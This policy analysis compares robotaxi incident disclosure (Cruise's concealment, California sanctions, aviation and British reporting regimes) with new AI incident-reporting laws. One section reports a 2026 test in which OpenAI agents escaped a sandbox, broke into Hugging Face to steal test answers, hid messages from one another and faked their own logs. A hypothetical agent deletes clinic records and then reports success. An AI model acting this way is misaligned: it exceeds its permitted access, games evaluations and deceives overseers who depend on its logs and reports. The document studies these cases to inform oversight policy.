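### What the omission cost Cruise

| Authority | When | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspended Cruise's driverless testing and deployment permits |
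| CPUC | June 2024 | $112,500 settlement |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty and extra reporting duties |
| U.S. Attorney's Office | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine |

The fines total about $2.1 million, which is trivial next to the more than $10 billion General Motors put into Cruise over eight years.

The suspension ended Cruise's driverless service in California, though the company could still test with a safety driver. The suspension had no fixed term and would last until Cruise met the DMV's requirements. Cruise soon stopped driverless service in other states too, its chief executive resigned, and in December 2023 it cut about 900 jobs, roughly a quarter of its staff.

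The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds for suspending Cruise's permits, and only one is misrepresenting safety information. The other three concern danger to the public, including a finding that the cars were not safe for public use. The department might well have suspended the permits over the dragging even if Cruise had described it fully on the first morning.

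The CPUC's case concerned only Cruise's candor. In December 2023 the commission ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face sanctions for giving incomplete information and for misleading public comments about its dealings with the commission. Cruise offered to settle in January. According to Cruise's filing, a judge then told the company to attach its law firm's report to the request for approval of the settlement. That condition was probably worth more than the $112,500, because the report revealed so much. Cruise published the report a few days before the deadline, so it may have intended to release it anyway.

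NHTSA's consent order also required Cruise to report, for at least two years, how many cars it ran, how far they drove, and which software changes affected safety. NHTSA has declined to collect mileage routinely from every robotaxi company, but it evidently found mileage useful for supervising a company it no longer trusted.

General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The suspension had kept Cruise off California's streets while Waymo expanded, so it probably made the business harder to save. But Cruise had been losing billions of dollars, and General Motors might have given up on it even without the crash. Counting the whole exit as a penalty for concealment would therefore overstate how strongly companies are deterred from concealing failures.

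### When concealment pays

A simple model shows why the difference between a fine and a lost permit matters. Suppose admitting a failure costs a company an amount D, for repairs, bad publicity and perhaps a pause in service. If the company hides the failure, it pays nothing unless somebody finds out, in which case it pays D plus an extra penalty S.

If the chance of discovery is p, hiding the failure costs p × (D + S) on average. Concealment is cheaper than disclosure when that is less than D, which means when

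p < D / (D + S).

With D at an illustrative $20 million, the threshold depends on S as follows:

| Extra penalty for concealment (S) | Concealment pays if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|
| $2.1 million, the total of Cruise's fines | 90% |
| $20 million | 50% |
| $100 million | 17% |
| $500 million, an illustrative value for a permit | 4% |

If only the fines were at stake, a company that expected an 80% chance of being caught would still save money on average by concealing. Concealment would cost it an average of 0.8 × $22.1 million, or $17.7 million, compared with $20 million for disclosure. If it could also lose its permit, it should disclose unless discovery is very unlikely.

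Regulators can also raise the chance of discovery. If they would discover one hidden failure in ten, the extra penalty must reach $180 million to make disclosure cheaper than concealment, but if they would discover half, $20 million is enough. Police notices, city records and riders' videos can therefore partly substitute for a larger penalty, and they are less likely to put an honest company out of business.

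### What the model leaves out

Cruise fits the model poorly. By the afternoon after the crash, two other agencies could have told the DMV about the dragging, so the chance of discovery was close to 100%. At that level, even Cruise's small fines make concealment a worse choice than disclosure, and a company that had done this calculation would have phoned the DMV.

Cruise's narrow idea of its duties and its poor organization seem to have mattered more than any calculation about penalties. No penalty could have persuaded the paralegal who drafted the one-day report to include something he said he did not know. A larger penalty might still have helped indirectly, by giving senior managers a reason to put someone in charge of checking what Cruise had told each agency.

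The model also assumes that a company has a single set of interests. An employee who insists on telling a regulator bad news may annoy their boss immediately, while the company pays any fine a year later. Disclosure could therefore be in the company's financial interest even though some of its employees gain from staying quiet.

How much disclosure harms a company also depends on when it discloses. A company may look more responsible if it reports a failure on the first day than if it admits it after a newspaper story. If honesty also helps the company get faster approvals later, disclosure could do it very little harm overall, or even benefit it.

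The largest omission is harm to the public. D and S are costs to the company, but a hidden fault can injure someone before anyone discovers it. Regulators therefore have reason to set S well above the company's break-even point.

A regulator that discovers concealment may still decide not to punish it. Companies care about the penalty they expect, so a severe sanction that the regulator almost never uses may not deter them.

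### California's power to suspend

The DMV's 2026 rules for deployed cars distinguish between failures that justify immediate action and those that require 30 days' written notice.

| What the DMV finds | How soon it can suspend, revoke or restrict the permit |
|---|---|
| The company misrepresented safety information about its driving system | Immediately |
| The company's deployed cars pose an imminent hazard | Immediately |
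| The driving system is under an open NHTSA recall | Immediately; a suspension covers only the recalled cars |
| The company gave incorrect or misleading information in an application, report or reply | After 30 days' notice |
| The company did not answer a request for information, or not in the time or manner specified | After 30 days' notice |
| The company broke another deployment rule | After 30 days' notice |

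The DMV could already suspend a company immediately for misrepresentation before these rules, and it did so with Cruise. But the rules don't define "misrepresentation" or "misleading", so it is unclear when an omission allows immediate suspension. A company that leaves out the worst part of a crash has arguably misrepresented it, but the company could reply that its report was merely misleading, which would give it 30 days. The DMV could avoid much of this argument by stating that leaving out a fact the company knows to be important counts as misrepresentation.

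A company has five days after an immediate order to ask for a hearing. The DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request, and the order stays in force meanwhile. At a hearing on a suspension, the company must show why the suspension should not continue. If the DMV has given 30 days' notice instead, a company that asks within ten days gets its hearing before the order takes effect.

The DMV's director, or a staff member the director appoints, decides the case. This helps the department act quickly, but it makes the DMV the first judge of its own decision. A company that believes officials have misunderstood a technical problem can fairly object to this, especially if it loses weeks of revenue before an outsider reviews the case.

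The rules do not list fines among the DMV's sanctions. For a minor offense such as a late report, the department can only ask again, limit the service or stop it.

### Restrictions short of suspension

The DMV can now limit a company's service without stopping it. When the department proposed this power, the California DMV (2025) explained that it was for incidents that "do not require a full suspension of the permit". It can:

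- reduce the number of cars in an area
- remove places, road types or weather conditions from the operational design domain
- shorten the hours of service
- require a test driver or support worker in the car

To get a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has dealt with the problem. The DMV can therefore use restrictions to get evidence about a remedy, which recall reports usually lack. The rules don't define what data are sufficient, so the value of this evidence depends on how demanding the DMV is.

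Before the DMV had these written powers, it tried a lighter measure. Cruise had permission to run 300 cars in San Francisco when one of them collided with a fire truck in August 2023, according to the California Senate Committee on Transportation's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), an analysis of a bill on emergency response. The next day, the DMV asked Cruise to cut that number by half, and Cruise agreed.

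Cruise's suspension in October 2023 took 22 days from the crash, or 11 from the day the DMV received the full video. The freeway restriction on Waymo in November 2026 took six days. These cases fit the idea that officials act sooner when the measure is milder, but there are only three of them, and Cruise was partly responsible for the delay in 2023.

There is less evidence that lighter sanctions make companies more willing to report. Cruise's San Francisco fleet had been cut in half less than seven weeks before the company failed to tell the DMV about the dragging. The cut may have made Cruise more anxious about further trouble, or it may have had no effect on how the company dealt with officials.

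In the model, deterrence depends on how likely a company thinks a sanction is, as well as on its size. Suppose a suspension would cost a company $500 million, but the DMV would impose one in only 1 of every 50 cases of concealment that it discovers. The expected penalty on discovery is $10 million, and concealment pays if the chance of discovery is below 67%. A restriction that costs $50 million but is imposed in four of every five discovered cases deters more, because the expected penalty rises to $40 million and the threshold falls to 33%.

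That result reverses if the DMV uses suspension even moderately often. If it suspends in one case in five, the expected penalty is $100 million and the threshold is 17%. With these figures, the restriction deters better only if the DMV would otherwise suspend in fewer than about 1 case in 12.

A restriction can also discourage reporting if it often follows an honest report. Suppose a company that admits a failure has an even chance of a restriction that would cost it $50 million. That adds $25 million to the expected cost of disclosure, raising it from $20 million to $45 million. If the expected penalty for concealment stays at $40 million, the threshold rises from 33% to 53%.

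The DMV can't promise to leave dangerous cars on the road because a company disclosed the danger, but it could promise to lift a restriction once the hazard is gone and to impose a further penalty on a company that hid the hazard. The sections of the rules on suspension and restriction do not mention credit for prompt disclosure. The department could still give credit, since it decides which measure to use, but a company would have to guess how much it would get.

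### Fines for blocking first responders

California's Senate Bill 1246 (Chapter 1021, Statutes of 2026), by Senator Dave Cortese, lets cities and counties seek fines from robotaxi companies starting July 1, 2028. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) announced the fines on October 6 in a notice titled *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

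The amounts are in section 38806 of the Vehicle Code, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), a legislative tracking page:

| Offense | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|
| A commercial driverless car obstructs or interferes with an emergency or police operation for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician | $10,000 per vehicle |
| The company does not immediately send a technician when the law requires one, or does not notify local authorities of a fleetwide failure | $5,000 per violation |

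A city attorney or county counsel has to sue, and a court decides whether to impose a penalty and how large it should be. The court must consider how serious the interference was and whether the company has interfered before. It may also consider causes outside the company's control. The money goes to the city or county that sued.

The $10,000 fine has an unusual advantage over the other penalties because it doesn't depend on the company's honesty. A dispatcher can record when the city asked for a technician, and the firefighters at the scene know when the car moved. In the model, this puts the chance of discovery close to 100%, so even a modest penalty may be effective.

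But 30 minutes is a long time in an emergency. During the December 2025 power outage, San Francisco called Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance, then had to call again 27 minutes later. Even if the first call had included a request for a technician, the $10,000 penalty would not have applied by the second call. A company might also argue that the 30 minutes do not start while a dispatcher is on hold, because nobody has received the request.

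The fines are small for a company of Waymo's size. San Francisco identified 42 robotaxi incidents during the outage. If each had involved a single car and met the 30-minute test, the fines would have totaled at most $420,000. The law's larger effect may be the cost of keeping enough technicians nearby to avoid the fines.

The $5,000 penalty is more closely connected to disclosure. If a shared system failure immobilizes a substantial number of a company's cars in a city, or is likely to, the company must immediately tell local authorities where the affected cars are and what state they are in. After the outage, Waymo took almost six weeks to say how many of its cars had been in the area. The new duty would probably have required a much earlier answer. Waymo could have argued that the failed traffic lights were not its own system, but its overloaded remote assistance was.

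Some of the duties the law creates carry no fine. Companies must give the DMV quarterly records of their technicians' response times, and the department must publish summary statistics for each company. Section 38806 provides no penalty for late or inaccurate records, so the DMV would have to use its permit powers. The section also provides no fine for leaving an emergency call unanswered for more than 30 seconds.

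An earlier draft of the law, which the California Senate Committee on Transportation reviewed in April, required technicians to arrive within 10 minutes and companies to have at least one remote worker for every three robotaxis. The committee estimated that Waymo had about one for every 40. The enacted law leaves response times to DMV guidelines and sets no ratio. Dropping the ratio was reasonable, because the committee found that researchers didn't agree on the right number, and a company can respond quickly with fewer staff if its cars rarely need help.

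### Protected reporting in US aviation

Aviation regulators have long tried to make it less risky to disclose mistakes. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

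The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licenses, so NASA agreed to receive the reports. NASA has no power to punish pilots. It removes identifying details, then issues warnings and adds reports to a public database. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can submit reports.

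Section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations bars the FAA from using these reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes, which the program excludes. The FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46 goes further. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it may still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their license if:

- the violation was inadvertent
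- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years
- the person sent NASA a report within 10 days

This makes disclosure less risky without protecting deliberate wrongdoing. A similar program could suit the remote assistants and field staff of robotaxi companies. After the Cruise crash, the people briefing regulators apparently never learned what the company's contractors had seen. If an independent body had accepted reports directly from such workers, they would have had another way to get the facts out of the company.

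But immunity would help these workers less than it helps pilots. Remote assistants who only advise cars need no DMV permit, so the DMV can't promise to let them keep one. They are more likely to fear losing their jobs, so protection against dismissal would probably matter more to them than protection against the regulator. Anonymity would also be harder to preserve, since an account of a robotaxi stalled at a particular junction may identify both the company and the shift.

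The FAA has a separate program for companies, described in its Advisory Circular 00-58. An airline can avoid a fine for an inadvertent violation if it promptly reports the violation before the FAA learns of it by other means, stops it at once, and carries out a lasting fix that the FAA accepts. The timing condition is useful because it rewards the airline for coming forward first. If California had such a program, Waymo could have reported its Phoenix work-zone failures in April 2026 knowing that the report itself would not bring a penalty.

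Forgiving companies that disclose violations can leave the danger in place, as happened with Southwest Airlines. In March 2007 Southwest disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks in the bodies of 46 aircraft. It kept flying them for several more days, and an FAA supervisor who was too close to the airline knew. The FAA later proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million. A program that forgives companies needs officials who will check that the danger has ended, but a regulator that depends on voluntary disclosures may be reluctant to check.

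Voluntary reports also give a poor idea of how common a problem is, because some people report far more readily than others. NASA warns users of its database about this. The secrecy that encourages reports would also leave cities no better informed than they are now. Protected reporting could add to California's compulsory reports, but it would be a bad replacement for them.

### Criminal offenses in Britain

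Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 encourages disclosure mainly by penalizing concealment. It creates a licensing system for two kinds of company. One is responsible for how an authorized car drives itself, and the other operates cars with nobody in charge inside. A robotaxi company might be both.

Section 24 makes it an offense for these companies to give the government false or misleading information relevant to vehicle safety, or to withhold such information when they have to provide it. A company has a defense if it took reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to prevent the offense. Section 25 creates an aggravated offense for cases involving death or serious injury. Each company must also nominate a person responsible for the information it provides, and that person can face prosecution and prison.

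The British law deals more directly with the kind of failure that occurred at Cruise. The American charge depended on the company's intent, while a British case would be mostly about its precautions. Nobody at Cruise was in charge of keeping its briefings consistent, so the company would have struggled to show due diligence. Naming one responsible person also gives that person a strong personal reason to ask whether a report is complete.

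The offenses punish dishonesty and carelessness about information, and an honest report of a bad crash is not a crime. In the model, the offenses raise S without changing D, which is what a regulator should want.

The objection is that fear of prison may make companies more cautious without making them more informative. The responsible person may have lawyers review every sentence, which delays urgent reports, or may send the regulator thousands of pages so that the company can't be accused of withholding anything. A busy analyst could easily miss the important page. Able engineers may refuse the job, leaving it to someone who understands the cars less well.

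If the government's requirements and questions are narrow, a company might fulfill its duty to provide information without disclosing a fault that nobody asked about. The detailed regulations will therefore matter as much as the offenses. The Act partly addresses the worry about blame by creating inspectors who investigate the causes of incidents but do not decide who is liable. Engineers may still hesitate to speak freely if they think prosecutors could use the same facts.

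The British government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so no court has yet decided how much checking counts as "all due diligence".

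## How far the robotaxi experience applies to other AI systems

No agency licenses chatbots or software agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email, databases and web browsers) the way California licenses robotaxis, but some of their developers now have to report failures. A California law requiring this took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The European Union has written a similar duty for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and medical devices.

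### What the new laws require

Under California's SB 53, developers of frontier models report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act is closely modeled on SB 53. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the final version, which the governor signed on March 27, 2026. Article 73 of the EU AI Act instead covers companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems.

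| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Three kinds of incident involving death, injury or catastrophe, and one in which a model deceives its developer | Same definition | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
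| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Each member country sets its own |

New York originally planned penalties of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*.

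California requires an AI incident report to contain only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. New York requires the same four, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Both states require less detail than the CPUC requires from a robotaxi company about a car that stops for two minutes.

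The public will see very little of what is reported to California. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though the state may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymized summaries. By contrast, NHTSA's public crash data let outsiders examine individual crashes, even with the narratives redacted.

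Under the published text of the EU AI Act, the reporting duty in *Article 73* starts on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, and until those apply the duty covers little. The definition of a serious incident is also vague. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of its terms undefined or barely described, and the Commission has published draft guidance to clarify them. A separate article requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says such a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make reporting a little less risky for providers.

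Congress could still override the state laws. A House draft in June 2026 would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). As of December 4, the three main federal bills on frontier AI were still proposals, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The White House has also ordered lawsuits and funding cuts to counter state AI laws, but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

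### The breach that nobody had to report

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could attack computer systems. It turned off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to a sandbox with no internet access. Agents running on two of the models found a previously unknown software flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test.

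Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). As with many stalled robotaxis, the first public account came from the affected party.

At a hearing on August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reports. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why it arguably fell outside the reporting requirement. Nobody died or was injured, which leaves only the deception category. That category applies only if a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Illinois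 has adopted the same definition.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. These findings make it much easier to argue that the agents were deceptive, though the condition about catastrophic risk remains doubtful. The case also shows a flaw in the law, because a developer may have to finish an investigation before it can tell whether it has anything to report. NHTSA avoids this problem by starting its deadline when a company receives an allegation, even an unverified one.

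The two groups saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them. According to Mission Local, their access covered 18 days of activity, although the company had detected something irregular in May, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. Cruise's law firm had much freer access, but even its report left the question of intent open.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked state agencies for advice on adding loss-of-control incidents to the definition. On November 18, the governor released their recommendations, which call for wider incident reporting and for giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting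 even stronger*, 2026). None of this is law yet. The legislature finished its session in August, so changes will probably have to wait until 2027.

### What robotaxi regulators have that others lack

Much of what regulators know about robotaxis comes from features of cars and streets, which other AI systems share only in part.

| Robotaxi | Chatbot | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is usually visible | Bad advice can stay in a private conversation | Missing money or files, often found later |
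| Bystanders see it | Usually only the user | Whoever is on the receiving end, if they notice |
| License plate | Users know the brand, but often not the version | May look like any other visitor to a website |
| One place and time | A time | A time, but actions may span several companies' computers |
| Sensor recordings | Conversation logs, with serious privacy problems | Logs divided among several companies |
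| Permit to withdraw | None | None |
| Miles driven | Conversations | Tasks, which vary enormously |

Bystander reports are probably the most important source of information that regulators would lose with other AI systems. A firefighter can see that a robotaxi is in the way, but someone who gets a wrong drug dose from a chatbot has no reason to complain if the answer sounds right. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents through the same portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. This is a good idea, but it only helps people who know that something went wrong and that an AI system caused it.

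For agents, the second problem may be fixable. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the policy institute IAPS, proposes persistent, verifiable identifiers for agents that interact with critical infrastructure. These would work like license plates. A bank or power company could identify the agent it had dealt with, and a regulator could ask the operator for that agent's records. Criminals' agents would presumably not carry genuine identifiers, so the scheme would be more useful for accidents than for attacks.

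Logs from agents also need more protection than a car's recordings. Robotaxi regulators have had to worry about companies leaving things out, but not about the driving software forging its own video. After the OpenAI breach, an investigator has to consider both omissions by the company and forgery by the agent. The obvious precaution is to keep a copy of the log where the agent can't change it, and to compare it with the records of the systems the agent used.

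AI developers don't need a permit that a regulator could withdraw, so SB 53 is enforced through fines, which the attorney general has to seek in court (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*). In the simple model of disclosure from the discussion of penalties, if admitting a failure would cost a company $20 million and hiding it adds a $1 million fine if discovered, concealment is cheaper unless the chance of discovery is above 95%. Large AI developers also care about their reputations, and may lose more from damage to them than from the fine. Still, SB 53 has no penalty equivalent to withdrawing a robotaxi company's permit, which ends its business in the state.

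Failure rates would be harder to compare fairly for AI agents than for cars. Miles differ too, but an agent's task could be anything from renaming a file to running a company's payroll. Task counts would make sense only within a category, such as payments made or records changed. Developers and their customers could often produce these counts, but none of the four items in a Californian report covers them.

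### An agent deletes a customer's records

In a hypothetical case, a dental clinic uses an agent to merge duplicate patient records. A small software firm sells the agent, which runs on a large developer's model. One night the agent deletes 3,000 records that were not duplicates and reports that the job is complete.

People notice a stalled robotaxi within minutes because it blocks the drivers behind it. In the clinic example, nobody notices the failure until a patient arrives 14 days later and the receptionist can't find her file. The clinic then calls the software firm, which may not tell the model's developer. So the developer, which has to report under SB 53, could be the last to find out, or never find out.

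A stalled robotaxi can count as a stoppage event even if nobody is hurt. But if an AI agent tidying a clinic's files accidentally lost records, its developer would have nothing to report under SB 53, provided nobody was injured and the agent did not deceive the developer to escape its controls. In Europe, the loss might count as serious harm to property, but the agent probably wouldn't be a high-risk system. European data protection law treats an accidental loss of personal data as a breach, which the clinic might have to report to a privacy regulator within 72 hours. That report would be about the data, and the clinic would have no particular reason to explain the agent's behavior.

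Even if the law covered the incident and set California's 15-day deadline, the report would be due 29 days after the deletion. Meanwhile, the same agent could be merging records at every other clinic that bought it. The CPUC's quarterly reports are even slower, but by the time they are due, someone has usually phoned about a car stalled outside a fire station.

The report would also have to include enough facts to identify the cause. The clinic's instruction may have been ambiguous. The software firm may have given the agent permission to delete records when it only needed to edit them. A database button labeled "archive" may have deleted records permanently, or the model may have deleted them despite a clear warning. Each explanation calls for a different fix, in most cases by a different company. "The agent deleted records in error" would meet a requirement for a short and plain statement,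 but readers couldn't tell from it which explanation was correct. Similarly, the public couldn't distinguish between possible explanations for Tesla's barricade crash until it could read that a remote operator had been driving.

Finally, someone needs the power to act on incident reports. The California DMV could limit a robotaxi fleet to fewer cars or streets. For the clinic's agent, the equivalent would be an order to remove its permission to delete until the software firm fixed the fault. This would take little effort and leave the rest of the product running. California's Office of Emergency Services has no power to order this, though the clinic can restore its backup, if it has one, and complain to the seller.

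### Proposals from researchers

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in dangerous fields, or expose safety or security failures, even if the events cause no harm. The robotaxi record supports their proposal, since the crash and stall rules did not cover Waymo's work-zone failures in Phoenix, which then recurred in the Bay Area.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes broader proposals to make companies report every incident and near miss, partly because harms that look trivial individually can become severe in aggregate. The robotaxi record is less encouraging for these proposals. A regulator would learn little from most reports of remote assistance stops, and California dropped its disengagement reports because they counted so many takeovers unrelated to a failure.

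Thresholds that two people would apply in the same way have worked better, such as a two-minute stop that needs outside help. For agents, the threshold might be an unauthorized action that took more than an hour to undo or could not be undone. The dental records would qualify, but a badly worded email would qualify only if the agent had sent it. Terms such as "deception" and "loss of control" are much harder to apply consistently, and Arnold and Llerena would treat them as sufficient grounds for a report but never as a requirement for one.

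*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says incident records should include activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the agent used. It separates what should go in the report from what companies should keep and hand over on request. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on 23 academic and industry experts, adds the agent's degree of autonomy, what it delegated, what it held in memory and how it interacted with other agents. Records of those interactions would have been essential in the OpenAI breach, where about 700 agents took part in the attack.

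Both proposals fit the robotaxi experience, in which the first report rarely established the cause of a failure but recordings often did. Companies should therefore have to keep far more data than they report. The experts also warn that reports might leak sensitive information and that attackers could target the reporting process. Robotaxi regulators have had few such problems, so their experience doesn't show how serious these would be for other AI systems.

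Arnold and Llerena would accept slower, periodic reports for many events, including ones like the OpenAI breach, so that engineers can deal with the problem first. If a full report would interfere with that work, the company could send a simple notice and explain later. The notice is the important part because a fault in shared software can recur within weeks, as it did in the work zones, and other companies can't protect themselves from a fault they haven't heard about. The later report also has to be compulsory. Under SB 53, a developer that learns more after filing "may" send an amended report, according to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack. Relying on voluntary amendments seems too optimistic, since Cruise omitted the dragging even from an update it was required to file.

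The suggestion that companies could anonymize and combine reports is harder to defend. The CPUC has already had to replace quarterly totals with individual reports because the totals gave it too little information. A regulator needs the individual cases, though anonymized summaries are a reasonable compromise for the public.

The same article criticizes state laws that restrict what agencies may share from companies' assessments of their internal use of AI. The criticism seems right, because California may not have heard about the Phoenix failures in time. An AI model is usually available everywhere at once, so a warning that stays in one state agency is even less useful than it would be for robotaxis.

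It is also unclear whether anyone can check the reports. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law for relying on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to reveal violations. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits of developers from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law does not. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, is more favorable to the law but agrees that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Two laws passed in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, set up state recognition for independent verifiers and AI auditors, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Auditors could partly make up for the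 lack of bystanders, provided the audited company doesn't choose which weeks they examine.

### Objections to the comparison

Robotaxis are a narrow product. Everyone agrees that a car should not drag a pedestrian, but people disagree about whether a chatbot's refusal to answer a medical question is a failure or a sensible precaution. Robotaxi regulators also inherited license plates, traffic police, crash forms and a recall system from a century of vehicle law. California's forms would be much less useful to a state that copied them without having those institutions.

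This is a strong argument against copying the details or expecting outsiders to catch what companies miss, but a weaker one against applying the evidence on candor. Cruise's paralegal wrote an incomplete report because nobody had told him about the dragging, and the same lapse could happen at any company with a deadline and a large legal department.

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 by arguing that disclosure and incident reporting leave room for experiments, while rigid technical requirements would not. But a wider definition of an incident would mostly add paperwork, and would not dictate how developers build their models.

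The reporting burden could matter for small developers. SB 53 mostly doesn't affect them, since few can afford to train a model large enough to be covered, and its fines apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A rule that covered the dental clinic's agent would apply to much smaller firms. NHTSA's crash reporting takes an estimated 19,208 hours a year across 106 companies, or about 181 hours each, which a carmaker can manage but a five-person firm would struggle with. Giving small sellers a short form and making the model's developer responsible for collecting similar cases would shift more of the work to the company that can handle it.

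Regulators could also receive more reports than they can review. NHTSA expects about 9,100 reports a year and thinks an analyst can review three-quarters of them in 15 minutes each. That is roughly 1,700 hours, or one person's working year, plus the time needed for the harder quarter. If AI agents carried out a billion tasks a year and one in 100,000 led to a report, a first look at 15 minutes each would occupy one or two analysts. At one in 1,000, it would take about 140. Whether the system is workable therefore depends on the reporting threshold, and nobody yet has good figures on how often agents fail in ways that matter.

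California could start with a fairly low threshold and raise it if it received too many reports to handle, much as NHTSA did when it stopped collecting reports of most minor crashes. For now its problem is too few reports. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.
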